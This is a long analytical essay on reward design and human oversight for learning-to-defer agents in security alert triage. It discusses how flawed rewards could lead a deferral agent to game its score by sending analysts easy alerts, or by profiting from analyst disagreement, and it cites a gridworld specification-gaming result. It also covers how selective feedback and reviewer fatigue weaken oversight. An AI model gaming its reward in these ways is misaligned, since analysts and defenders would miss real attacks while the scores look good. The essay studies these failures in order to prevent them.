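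In a SOC, this formula could reward the wrong deferrals. An accepted alert's final verdict is a copy of the prediction, so a careless designer might let the software count every accepted verdict as correct. Accepting would then always score 1. With a bonus of 0.05, deferring an easy alert scores 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04, and deferring a hard one scores 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. The agent would therefore defer all the easy alerts and accept all the hard ones. The same happens with any bonus between 0.01 and 0.10.

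The table shows what the agent gains by deferring an alert instead of accepting it. Its first row shows the errors that a review actually prevents.

| Reward | Easy alert | Hard alert | Which alerts fill a queue of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors prevented by the review | 0 | +0.20 | Hard |
| Analyst's accuracy, minus a charge for time | +0.94 | +0.40 | Easy |
| Charge for time, with a quota | −0.05 | −0.50 | Easy |
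| Fixed charge of 1 per deferral | −1 | −1 | No preference |
| Analyst's result + 0.05, all outcomes known | +0.05 | +0.25 | Hard |
| Analyst's result + 0.05, accepted verdicts counted as right | +0.04 | −0.05 | Easy |

A SOC would also need to reverse the sign of *λ*. Boominathan and colleagues penalise interrupting the doctor, who decides by default. In a SOC the machine decides by default and the analyst's time is scarce, so *λ* should be negative and equal to −*c*/*C*, the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. With known outcomes and a *λ* of −0.05, deferring an easy alert scores 0.94 against 0.99 for accepting it, and deferring a hard one scores 0.85 against 0.70. The reward then favours accepting easy alerts and deferring hard ones, as the SOC wants.

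### The reward in Jalalvand and colleagues' system

The formula that Jalalvand and colleagues published gives zero for every accepted alert. The incentive this creates differs from the apparent one, which is to accept the hard alerts.

If the agent defers an alert and the analyst confirms the predictor's priority, the agent loses 5 points. If the analyst changes the priority, the agent gains between 1 and 9 points, depending on the priority that the analyst chooses. Let *R* be that gain, and assume for now that the analyst is always right. If the predictor is wrong with probability *e*, deferring earns on average

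*eR* − 5(1 − *e*),

which is more than zero when *e* is above 5/(5 + *R*). For an alert that would turn out to be critical, *R* is 9 and the threshold is 5/14, or about 36%. The table gives the other thresholds, with the implied cost of a miss and the reward for each minute of review, both worked out from the published values.

| Analyst's new priority | Reward for the correction | Defer if chance of error exceeds | Implied cost of a miss | Assumed review time (minutes) | Reward per minute |
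|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9 | 36% | 14 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| High | 7 | 42% | 12 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 5 | 50% | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Low | 3 | 63% | 8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Normal | 1 | 83% | 6 | 1 | 1.0 |

An equivalent reward shows where the implied penalty for a miss comes from. It subtracts 14 points for accepting a wrong verdict on a critical alert, nothing for accepting a correct one, and 5 points for every deferral. Deferring is then 14 − 5 = 9 points better than accepting if the verdict is wrong, and 5 points worse if it is right. These differences are the same as in the published formula, so both rewards favour the same action for any single decision. The published formula is the learning-to-defer rule with *C* = 14, *c* = 5 and *h* = 0, so giving zero for accepting is not a flaw in itself.

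This equivalence holds for decisions taken one at a time. It is less exact over a longer period, because each review also adds an answer to the store of checked alerts and so changes which alerts the agent handles later. It can also fail when the analyst's time runs out, because a penalty for misses could count errors on alerts the agent never reached, whereas the published formula does not score those alerts.

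Unlike the reward for analyst accuracy, this formula ranks hard alerts above easy ones. If every predictor error in the 1,000-alert example were a missed critical alert and the analyst were always right, deferring an easy alert would earn −4.86 points and deferring a hard one −0.80. Both numbers are negative, so the agent would defer neither. The agent can also keep an alert when the possible errors differ in severity. Suppose the predictor rates an alert medium, with a 70% chance of being right, a 20% chance that the alert is critical and a 10% chance that it is normal. Deferring earns 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.6, so under this formula the agent should accept the medium rating despite the 20% chance that the alert is critical.

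The reason is that the penalty for missing a critical alert is only 2.8 times the penalty for a review (14/5). In the earlier laptop example, the ratio of error to review was about 29, and a 3.4% advantage for the analyst was enough to justify deferring. A high review penalty makes some sense when one analyst faces 400 alerts an hour, because it keeps the queue short. Jalalvand and colleagues also say that users can adjust the values and that tuning them wasn't the purpose of their study. Still, a SOC that copied the published numbers would accept considerable risk on its most serious alerts.

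#### Paying for disagreement

The reward has a more serious weakness when analysts make mistakes. The agent earns it whenever the analyst's priority differs from the predictor's, whether or not the analyst is right. If the two priorities differ with probability *d*, the average reward for deferring is *Cd* − *c*, while the true value of the review is *C*(*e* − *h*) − *c*. These are equal only if *d* = *e* − *h*.

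Suppose the analyst corrects a share *s* of the predictor's errors, always to the right priority, and overturns a share *f* of its correct verdicts. Then

*d* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*, whereas *e* − *h* = *es* − (1 − *e*)*f*.

The last term is the probability that the analyst changes a correct verdict to a wrong one. The reward for the review increases with this probability, although it should decrease.

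Suppose the predictor makes 10 errors on 100 alerts. The analyst corrects 9 of them but also overturns 40% of the 90 correct verdicts, which is 36. The final record has 37 errors, 27 more than before the reviews, and the log has 45 disagreements. If the analyst rates all 45 alerts critical, the agent earns 45 × 9 − 55 × 5 = 130 points for deferring the 100 alerts. With an analyst who was always right, the agent would have lost 360 points and learned to accept the predictor's verdicts.

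These numbers are invented, and the result depends on a fairly poor analyst. The total falls to 40 points if the new priorities are high and to −50 if they are medium. For critical alerts, deferring starts to increase the agent's reward when the analyst overturns about 30% of correct verdicts. That rate would be very high if the analyst only had to decide whether an attack is real. It is less far-fetched with five priorities, because changing "high" to "critical" counts as a full correction.

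The resulting queue would favour alerts that confuse analysts rather than easy ones. An example is the malware traffic hidden among 100,000 connections, which the machine should have kept. Analysts' mistakes would also spread to later alerts through the store of checked alerts. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that the store has no way to revise a wrong answer, and suggest having several analysts confirm each entry or having experts audit the store regularly. Their experiments couldn't reveal the problem with the reward because the simulated analyst always gave the correct label.

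#### Reward per minute of review

The remaining weakness concerns the analyst's limited time. In the table above, deferring a medium alert that the agent is certain to get wrong earns 2.5 points per minute of review, compared with 2.0 for a critical one. In the 48 minutes available each hour, an analyst could correct 24 medium alerts, for 120 points, or ten critical alerts, for 90 points with three minutes left over. An agent that maximised its reward within those minutes would therefore choose the medium alerts first. Critical alerts would come first only if correcting one earned more than 11.25 points instead of 9.

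A critical review takes 2.25 times as long as a medium one. Favouring medium alerts is therefore reasonable if missing a critical alert is only slightly worse than missing a medium one, but few security teams would consider the difference that small.

Nobody has observed the published agent behaving this way. Its state doesn't include the analyst's remaining time, so it cannot learn to save minutes for the alerts with the best return. The system also puts the alerts with the highest predicted priority first in the list. The incentive would start to matter if a developer added the remaining time to the state, which is an obvious improvement to try.

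### Surgeons and their report cards

People also respond to scores that count only the cases they take on, and some of the best evidence comes from heart surgery. In December 1990, New York State began to publish each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both in November of that year. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were but counted only patients who had the operation, so a surgeon who turned away a risky patient kept a possible death out of the score. Similarly, a deferral agent scored on analysts' accuracy keeps a possible error out of its score when it keeps a hard alert instead of sending it to an analyst.

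Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, measured the effect using Medicare records for patients aged 65 and over from 1987 to 1994. They compared the change in the two states after publication with the change over the same period in states without such report cards. Comparing only bypass patients would have left out those whom surgeons declined, as the published rates did, so they also followed about 1.8 million patients admitted with heart attacks. Heart attacks are emergencies that nearly always lead to hospital admission, and surgeons have little influence over who has one, so this group included patients whom surgeons declined.

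They judged how ill patients had been beforehand by their hospital use in the previous year, a rough measure but one the report cards couldn't have affected. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart-attack patients did not. Among heart-attack patients, the chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from an average of 13.1%, and all of the increase went to people who hadn't been in hospital the year before. The sicker patients got no more bypasses than before, and fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open an artery.

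Sicker patients then did worse, with more repeat heart attacks and a rise of about two percentage points in their rate of readmission for heart failure. Their death rate rose by about 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in another. Healthier patients gained slightly. Among patients who had a bypass, however, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York had found a similar fall and attributed it to better care, but Dranove and colleagues argue that the fall came from operating on healthier people. Separating these two explanations required data on patients who didn't have surgery.

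They give three reasons why a surgeon or hospital might avoid the sickest patients even though the states adjusted for illness:

- Doctors know things about a patient that the state's records leave out, so they can pick patients who are healthier than they look on paper.
- Weak hospitals do almost as well as strong ones on healthy patients, so treating mainly healthy patients hides the difference.
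- Results for very ill patients vary more, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation.

The first reason applies directly to a deferral agent whose state contains information that its score doesn't correct for, but the last doesn't apply, because training an agent to maximise its average reward gives it no particular incentive to avoid risk.

Dranove and colleagues also cite survey evidence of selection. In the survey, 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists found it harder to place severely ill patients. The main results held up when the comparison included only three neighbouring states, though some became less certain. But the report cards also led to better matching of patients to hospitals, with teaching hospitals taking on more of the severely ill. The study covers at most four years, and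 Dranove and colleagues warn that improvements in quality might take longer to appear.

They found no robust sign of selection in California and Wisconsin, which published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so declining to operate didn't remove a patient from the count. The comparison is suggestive at best, because those report cards relied on less detailed records and may have had little influence.

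Later work disputes how general the effect is. Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality of Care?*, examined Pennsylvania from 1990 to 1992, when hospitals already had a reason to improve their future scores but patients couldn't yet see them. The scheme lowered the death rate among bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points. Selecting healthier patients and providing better care should both lower that rate, so Chen and Meinecke conclude that neither happened. This challenges the idea that an incentive alone is enough, but it doesn't directly contradict the earlier study, which dates the effect in Pennsylvania from 1993, after the scores were published.

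Theory also suggests that selection occurs only under some conditions. *Why are health care report cards so bad (good)?* (Chen, 2011) presents a model in which report cards reveal quality without causing selection when all hospitals receive the same mix of patients. If referring doctors send them different mixes, a good hospital may have to turn patients away to show that it is good. *Hospital report cards* (Chen and Sivey, 2021) models two hospitals that can raise their scores either by improving care or by avoiding severely ill patients. Better public information always raises quality in this model but leads to selection only when the information is fairly precise. The incentive to select disappears if the score corrects perfectly for how ill patients are.

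A deferral agent rewarded for analysts' accuracy is in a worse position than a hospital because its score isn't adjusted for difficulty and it has no equivalent of better care, since it can only choose alerts. Chen and Sivey also assume that each additional refusal burdens a hospital more than the last, for example because auditors ask it to justify its refusals. The agent faces no such burden when it accepts a hard alert, unless somebody checks the alerts it accepts.

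## What happens when only deferred alerts are checked

The deferral agent has to learn how often the predictor is wrong on each kind of alert, usually from selective feedback, where the true answer becomes known only for deferred alerts. As a result, the agent can keep accepting the predictor's answers on hard alerts indefinitely, even if its reward fully penalizes every error.

### How a few lucky reviews can end the checking

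Suppose a new kind of alert appears, for logins through an unfamiliar cloud service, and the predictor gets 30% of them wrong. Suppose also that analysts are always right and that a review costs 15% as much as an error. The agent should then defer any kind of alert on which the predictor's error probability *e* is above 0.15, including all of these logins.

The agent doesn't know *e*, so it defers the first five logins and estimates *e* as the share of reviewed verdicts that were wrong. It goes on deferring as long as the estimate is above 0.15. Things can then go wrong as follows:

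1. The predictor happens to be right on all five logins. The chance of this is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.
2. The estimate of *e* is now zero, so the agent starts to accept these logins.
3. Accepted alerts produce no labels, so the estimate stays at zero.
4. The predictor still gets 30% wrong. Over the next 1,000 logins it makes about 300 errors that nobody sees, whereas reviewing all of them would have cost as much as 150 errors.

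The reviews can still end after one error among the first five. The estimate is then 0.20 and the reviews continue, but two more correct verdicts lower it to 1/7, or 0.14, and the agent stops. Counting both routes, the reviews end by the seventh login about 34% of the time.

Bad luck in the early verdicts does far less damage. Suppose the predictor errs on only 5% of some other kind of alert, but one of the first five verdicts is wrong. The agent keeps deferring and receiving labels, and two more correct verdicts are enough to bring the estimate below 0.15. Further reviews correct an estimate that is too high, but one that is too low persists because the reviews stop. Across many kinds of alert, the lasting mistakes are therefore mostly cases where the agent trusts the predictor too much.

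This can look the same as reward gaming in the log, with hard alerts accepted and no recorded errors among them. It isn't reward gaming, though, because the agent gains nothing from the hidden errors.

Jalalvand and colleagues' agent could have the same problem. In their system, accepting an alert always scores zero, while a review that confirms the predictor scores minus 5. A few such reviews early on can push the estimated value of deferring below that of accepting. After that, the agent defers similar alerts only when it explores at random, so a SOC that switched exploration off after training would stop getting these reviews.

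### Selective labels

Selective feedback also makes it hard for anyone else to evaluate the system. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem, known as selective labels, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. The name comes from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and bail is the standard example. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing them.

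Judges also know things that the records leave out. They learn from the trial and from dealing with the defendant, as Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) note in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, citing Lakkaraju and colleagues. Two defendants with identical records may therefore differ in ways that influenced which of them went free, so the behavior of the one released is a poor guide to how the other would have behaved.

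A SOC has an advantage over a court if its agent decides only from logged features. When such an agent defers some alerts of a kind and accepts others that look the same, the reviewed alerts can represent the rest. When it defers none of them, as after the lucky streak above, there are no reviewed alerts to compare with the accepted ones. D'Amour was commenting on new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for estimating performance from selectively labelled data. Better methods can extract more information from the labels a SOC has, but any estimate for a kind of alert that nobody reviews has to rest on assumptions.

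### An algorithm that keeps reviewing unfamiliar cases

One remedy is to treat the predictor as unreliable on any kind of case that humans have rarely checked. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm based on this idea, called KL-PBD. In the paper's setting, a language model answers questions and a few experts can check its answers. The model answers each question 20 times, and the number of matching answers gives one of 21 confidence levels. The algorithm is given only this level. It either accepts the most common answer or queues the question for an expert, and it gets feedback on whether the model was right only after an expert finishes the review.

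*C* and *c* are again the costs of an error and a review. Let *B* be the number of questions already waiting and *w* the cost of keeping one of them waiting for a round. The cost of a round is then

- *wB* + *c* if the algorithm defers the new question;
- *wB* + *C* if it accepts a wrong answer;
- *wB* if it accepts a right answer.

If the error rates were known, the best policy would be to defer whenever

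*Ce* > *M*,

where *M* is *c* plus the expected future cost of making the queue longer. This is the learning-to-defer rule with a human who never errs (*h* = 0) and a review price that rises with the queue. In the main experiments, *C* is 1, *c* is 0.25, *w* is 0.03, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round. With these values *M* is never below about 0.31, even when the queue is empty, so a review is worthwhile only at confidence levels where the model is wrong more than 31% of the time.

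KL-PBD has to estimate *e* from the completed reviews. Instead of taking the observed accuracy at face value, it uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the labels. If the model was right in a share *a* of *n* reviews, this lower confidence bound is the smallest *q* for which

*n* × kl(*a*, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*.

*T* is the total number of rounds, and

kl(*a*, *q*) = *a* log(*a*/*q*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*))

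measures how badly a true accuracy of *q* would fit an observed accuracy of *a*. With few reviews, even a very low *q* passes the test. With no reviews, the algorithm sets the accuracy to zero.

If reviews of the logins finish at once and *T* is 100,000, the right-hand side is about 14. After five correct verdicts, the lower bound on accuracy is only 6%, so the algorithm keeps deferring. The bound would pass 85%, the accuracy above which accepting has a lower expected loss than deferring, only after 86 correct verdicts in a row. A predictor that errs 30% of the time has less than a one in a trillion chance of such a streak.

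This caution leads to extra review of easy alerts. For a kind of alert on which the predictor is wrong 5% of the time, the algorithm needs roughly 275 reviews before it starts to accept. After subtracting the errors they prevent, the loss from those reviews equals the loss from about 28 errors. Wrongly accepting the logins causes a greater loss after fewer than 200 of them. A newly installed agent may therefore have a good reason to send analysts many easy alerts. The pattern is more worrying if it continues for kinds of alert that analysts have already confirmed hundreds of times.

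Saketos and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best policy if the true accuracy at every level were known. For *K* levels and *T* questions, they prove that KL-PBD's regret grows at most in proportion to √(*KT*), apart from logarithmic factors. If every level's accuracy is at least *γ* away from the thresholds where the best decision changes, the bound is proportional to *K* log *T*/*γ*. Going from 100,000 questions to a million multiplies the first bound by about 3.2 and the second by 1.2, so regret per question shrinks towards zero in both cases. For an agent that has wrongly stopped reviewing a level, the same increase multiplies the loss by ten. They also prove that no algorithm can improve much on KL-PBD's rates.

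The guarantee applies only to learning the average accuracy of each level. The ideal policy in the comparison uses the same 21 levels, so neither it nor KL-PBD can separate easy and hard cases that fall in the same level.

#### Results with language models

Saketos and colleagues tested three small Qwen models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). They ran each of the nine model-dataset pairs 100 times over 100,000 questions, using the datasets' own answers in place of experts. They compared KL-PBD with a greedy version that uses the observed accuracy instead of the lower bound, and with a version that learns nothing and treats the model's confidence score as its accuracy. They also tested KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of their algorithm. The table gives the average regret for the largest model.

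| Questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Trusts the confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| Competition mathematics | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Medical exams | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |

Each error counts as 1, so the greedy version's regret on the medical questions equals 2,237 extra wrong answers. Trusting the confidence score worked very badly there because the score was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the model was wrong 21% of the time. On competition mathematics the score was more informative, and trusting it beat KL-PBD, though not KL-PBD+. Learning can therefore do worse than trusting the confidence score when that score is already good.

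The greedy version's losses continued in longer runs. Between 10,000 and 200,000 medical questions, its regret rose from 234 to 4,718, roughly in proportion to the number of questions. KL-PBD's regret rose from 52 to 115.

In an appendix, Saketos and colleagues test whether the lucky-streak mechanism explains these losses by comparing each greedy run's final regret with the share of questions it deferred. The correlation was between −0.85 and −0.95 in all nine combinations, so runs that deferred less tended to have higher regret. For the oldest model on competition mathematics, the deferral rate ranged from 15% to 31% and the regret from 11 to 10,658. Every run used the same algorithm on the same problem, so these differences were due to chance. The luckiest run's regret of 11 was far below KL-PBD's average of 299, but a SOC gets only one run and can't tell from its own labels whether that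 run was lucky.

The greedy version is a weak baseline because its accuracy estimate jumps from 0% to 100% after one correct label. Requiring, say, 30 reviews of every level would avoid many of the worst runs. Another comparison algorithm forces some deferrals at random, with a probability that falls to 0.6% by the end. KL-PBD had lower regret than that algorithm in all nine combinations, though the other algorithm also adapts slowly for unrelated reasons.

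A better predictor can also slow learning. Halfway through one run on school mathematics, KL-PBD had collected 9,901 labels for a weak model but only 2,649 for a stronger one, because the stronger model needed fewer reviews. As a result, KL-PBD kept deferring some questions that the ideal policy would have accepted.

These results apply only partly to security because they assume that the experts are always right and that the mix of questions and the accuracy at each level never change. But attackers change their methods. If the predictor is reliable on some kind of alert, KL-PBD will eventually accept such alerts, and labels for them will become scarce or stop. If attackers then start to imitate those alerts, the algorithm may get no new evidence of the change, and hundreds of old labels will outweigh the few new ones that do arrive.

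### When reviews have to wait

Sending every uncertain case to a human also causes problems if reviews are slow. Saketos and colleagues used 50,000 medical questions to test a cautious learner that ignores the review queue. When experts answered at once, its regret was 158, compared with 113 for KL-PBD. When experts had only a 20% chance of finishing a review in each round, its regret was 10,060, compared with 66 for KL-PBD. The two algorithms in this test that ignored the queue kept it full 41% to 56% of the time.

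*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies the same problem on social platforms. It cites Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. In its model, the machine decides at once whether a post stays up, and a reviewer can later reverse the decision. People view a post for only a limited time, so a late review prevents little harm.

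Their rule sends a post to reviewers if the expected harm of relying on the machine, over the whole time people will view the post, exceeds the expected harm of delaying other reviews. It estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. A post might therefore get a review in a quiet hour but not in a busy one, whereas the fixed thresholds common in practice don't adjust for how busy reviewers are.

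Lykouris and Weng also argue that caution about little-known cases isn't enough when the machine is still learning which decision to make. Suppose 95% of one type of post is harmful. A platform that knew this would remove all such posts and be wrong only 5% of the time, so human review would seem to add little. But a platform with few labels might leave them all up and be wrong 95% of the time. The standard cautious rule counts the harm that remains under the better of the two automatic decisions, so it leaves out the value of learning which one is better. Their algorithm therefore reserves at most one place in the queue for a post chosen for the value of its label, and reviewers take that post first. KL-PBD doesn't need this because its language model is fixed and labels affect only the decision to defer.

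The two papers' regret figures aren't comparable. Lykouris and Weng compare their algorithm with an ideal in which every post sent for review is reviewed immediately, while Saketos and colleagues compare KL-PBD with an ideal policy that has to wait in the same queue. Both papers assume that reviewers are always right.

### How the queue changes the reviewer

Real reviewers make mistakes, and their error rate depends partly on what the machine shows them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* with 198 people recruited online. Each person judged whether 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80, and they were chosen so that its predictions were right on exactly half. The photographs came with no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or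 both the notice and the prediction.

With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. Telling them only that the model had deferred raised this to 61.9%. Showing them the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The drop came from photographs the model had got wrong. People who saw only the prediction were right on 41.9% of these, which is worse than guessing and 8.7 percentage points lower than with no message. On photographs the model had got right, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points.

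The net effect of showing a prediction therefore depends on which cases the machine defers. If the two effects stayed the same in other queues, the prediction would help whenever

5.1(1 − *e*) > 8.7*e*,

or when the model is wrong on less than about 37% of the deferred cases. A SOC that tested its screens on a queue of easy alerts might conclude that analysts should see the predictor's verdict, even though the same screen would mislead them on hard alerts. The effects probably wouldn't stay exactly the same, because people may rely more on a model that is usually right.

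Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral message worked because people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They didn't measure how long people took, so this remains a guess. If they are right, an agent that defers easy alerts would gradually make the message less effective, because analysts would learn that deferred alerts are usually easy.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other data or for experts. The session also lasted just 20 to 30 minutes and contained only deferred photographs, so it can't show how months of easy cases would affect an analyst's attention.

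#### Fatigue, skill and trust

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what might happen if long queues tire a person who approves or rejects actions proposed by coding agents. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With the limit set at 25 reviews, sending the reviewer 64% of 125 actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through.

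Turan acknowledges that more review made the outcome worse only because of the assumed fatigue curve. The curve wasn't fitted to data from people. It also depends on the number of reviews and not their length, although ten minutes on a hard alert may be more tiring than one minute on an easy one.

If the curve is even roughly right, easy deferrals make reviewers more likely to miss later dangerous alerts, an effect that *C*(*e* − *h*) > *c* leaves out. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer would always catch a dangerous alert at the front of the queue, but would have a 48% chance of catching it after 50 easy alerts. The human error probability *h* on a hard alert would then depend on both the alert itself and how many others the agent deferred before it.

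Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that prolonged use of automation weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They also cite studies that report overreliance, reduced vigilance and loss of skill. In one example, experienced developers supervising coding agents relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

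This position paper has no measurements of its own, and much of the evidence it cites is about people who use AI to write, program or make decisions. Applying that evidence to analysts with a queue of easy alerts is a further inference. It is plausible, because an analyst who has confirmed 99 verdicts in a row has little reason to doubt the next one, and gets no practice at hard alerts without ever seeing them.

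Loss of skill could also make a bad policy look justified. Suppose the agent in the 1,000-alert example defers none of the hard alerts for a year, and analysts' error rate on them rises from 10% to the predictor's 30% for lack of practice. Human review would then no longer reduce errors, and the learning-to-defer rule would correctly leave these alerts with the machine. A test based on the analysts' current error rate would not detect the problem. To detect it, a SOC would need to know how well its analysts did before the agent was deployed, or how well they could do after retraining.

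### When reviews become training data

Analysts' decisions can also shape the next version of the predictor. Lykouris and Weng quote Meta as saying that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. When deferral is selective, training on those decisions can reinforce the original pattern.

The agent in the earlier example defers 100 easy alerts out of 1,000. The reviews contain about one predictor error and no hard alerts, so retraining on them teaches the predictor almost nothing about the cases where it is weak. The error rate estimated from the log would also be 1%, although the true rate is 3.9%. Adding the 900 accepted alerts to the training data, with their verdicts treated as correct, would be worse, because about 38 of those verdicts are wrong, including 30 on hard alerts, and the predictor would learn to repeat those errors.

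Mitchell and colleagues warn that a similar loop could affect language models, which developers commonly train on human feedback. They argue that weaker oversight would also worsen the approvals used for training, but they did not measure this effect. Bondi and colleagues' experiment supports one step of the argument. When people saw only the model's prediction, they gave the same wrong answer as the model on 58% of the photographs it had misjudged, compared with 49% when they saw no message. If those answers became training labels, they would confirm more of the model's mistakes.

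Wrong confirmations also defeat KL-PBD's protection. Suppose analysts correct only 40% of the predictor's errors on the cloud-service logins and never overturn a correct verdict. If the true error rate is 30%, the logged rate is 12%, which is below the 15% at which deferring becomes worthwhile. The lower confidence bound accounts for having too few labels but not for wrong labels, so more reviews only add to the apparent evidence for accepting the predictor's verdicts. Until the algorithm stops deferring, 18 of every 100 reviewed logins enter the training data with a wrong verdict that an analyst has confirmed.

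## What alert-triage experiments show

No published study appears to have shown that a trained deferral agent sent analysts easy alerts because doing so raised its reward. To show this, a study would have to track the predictor's error rates on deferred and accepted alerts as the reward rose during training, then change the reward and check whether the agent's choices changed too. Existing experiments do at most part of this.

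Small agents do exploit flawed rewards in other tasks. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained on a proxy reward in a simulated cleaning task scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. It was a deep Q-network, the same basic type of learner as Jalalvand and colleagues' deferral agent, so this kind of exploit doesn't require a large model. Another agent, trained with an added constraint, earned 2 of the 4 available points of true reward but also scored 23 on the proxy, so the difference between the two agents didn't show in their proxy scores.

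The closest result in security comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which tests language models that can close alerts without human review. Before tuning, one small model closed 99% of the false alarms but also 84% of the alerts from real attacks. Reinforcement learning made the tuned model close more alerts, though the amount varied widely across three runs.

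The reward checked each verdict against the true label, so it caught wrong closures, even though this may look like an agent learning to hide cases. The study also tested a complete pipeline in which a fixed rule kept most of the detected attacks away from the model. The version with reinforcement learning removed 4 of the remaining 25 attacks from the queue entirely, while the version with only supervised training removed 15. Reinforcement learning can increase closures, but these experiments give no evidence that a loophole in the reward caused the increase.

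### Twelve simulated weeks with one analyst

Jalalvand and colleagues tested their deferral agent much more fully. They ran the whole system, called L2DHF (learning to defer with human feedback), on two public collections of labelled network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. Each run covered about 806,000 alerts over 12 simulated weeks, with a single simulated analyst who was always right but had limited time.

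The results distinguish between processed and unprocessed alerts. An alert is processed if the agent reaches it before the analyst's time runs out, whether the agent then accepts or defers. Unprocessed alerts keep the predictor's priority.

On UNSW-NB15, the predictor was always right about normal alerts, so the agent had to handle only the others, about 37 an hour, and it deferred 14 of them on average. The predictor alone misranked 1,344 critical alerts, while the full system misranked 197, or 85% fewer. Deferring 14 of the 37 alerts at random would have corrected only about 38% of the errors. The store of checked alerts may account for some of the corrections, but the agent almost certainly chose much better than chance. Its reward should produce this behavior when the analyst is always right.

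Deferrals also fell from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. Jalalvand and colleagues count this as analyst time saved. An agent that had stopped checking some kinds of alert after a few lucky reviews could produce the same fall, but the low number of misranked alerts makes that unlikely here.

#### The missing critical alerts

The most striking result comes from CICIDS2017, where L2DHF's accuracy on critical alerts was 100%, compared with 62.4% for the predictor alone. But the perfect score covers only the 348 critical alerts that the system processed, which is 63% of the 553 in the run. The paper gives an accuracy of 62.4% for the other 205. Over all critical alerts, accuracy was therefore

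(348 × 1.00 + 205 × 0.624) / 553 ≈ 0.86.

That is 38% better than the predictor, whereas the paper reports a 60% improvement. Jalalvand and colleagues make the same objection to one of their comparison systems, calling its high accuracy misleading because it processed so few alerts.

Even 86% may be too high. The 62.4% is the predictor's average over all critical alerts, and the paper applies it to the unprocessed ones without measuring them separately. But L2DHF processes alerts in order of predicted priority, so the critical alerts most likely to go unprocessed are those the predictor has rated normal.

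Judging by the published numbers, this probably happened often. At 62.4% accuracy, the predictor misranked about 208 of the 553 critical alerts, and 205 went unprocessed. The paper describes 21 of the misranked critical alerts individually, and the predictor had rated all of them normal. L2DHF processed only 3% of the truly normal alerts, so it can't have reached the bottom of the list often.

If the unprocessed critical alerts were mostly the misranked ones, the predictor had already been right about nearly all of the 348 that L2DHF processed. Accuracy over all 553 would be about 63%, hardly better than with no analyst. The published tables can't confirm this, but a count of the critical alerts that the analyst corrected would show whether it is true. Either way, it wouldn't be reward gaming, because the designers fixed the order of the list and the agent didn't learn it.

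#### A poor queue without a reward

One comparison system uses a three-out-of-four confidence threshold. It has no reward and does not learn during the run, yet its queue did little to help catch attacks. The table shows accuracy on CICIDS2017, with the number of processed alerts in brackets.

| True priority | Predictor alone | Confidence threshold | L2DHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 62.4% | 60.0% (450) | 100% (348) |
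| High | 93.2% | 93.7% (28,202) | 100% (15,807) |
| Medium | 71.8% | 75.8% (100,203) | 99.4% (40,416) |
| Normal | 96.8% | 99.9% (570,449) | 95.2% (20,853) |

The threshold rule removed nearly all the errors on normal alerts but very few of those on other alerts. Jalalvand and colleagues attribute this to the analyst's limited time, since reviewing normal alerts left many severe ones unreviewed.

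Their own figures point to another cause. The simulated analyst is never wrong, so any error on a processed alert must come from an alert that the rule accepted. About 24,000 of the processed medium alerts ended up with the wrong priority, which means at least three classifiers agreed on a wrong answer each time. More analyst time wouldn't have helped with these alerts, because the rule relies on confidence and would still have accepted the predictor's confident errors.

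The threshold rule rated 48 normal alerts as threats, compared with 992 for L2DHF. But it misranked 2,788 medium alerts and 206 high ones, compared with 237 and 4 for L2DHF. Jalalvand and colleagues reasonably prefer L2DHF's mistakes because they are less harmful.

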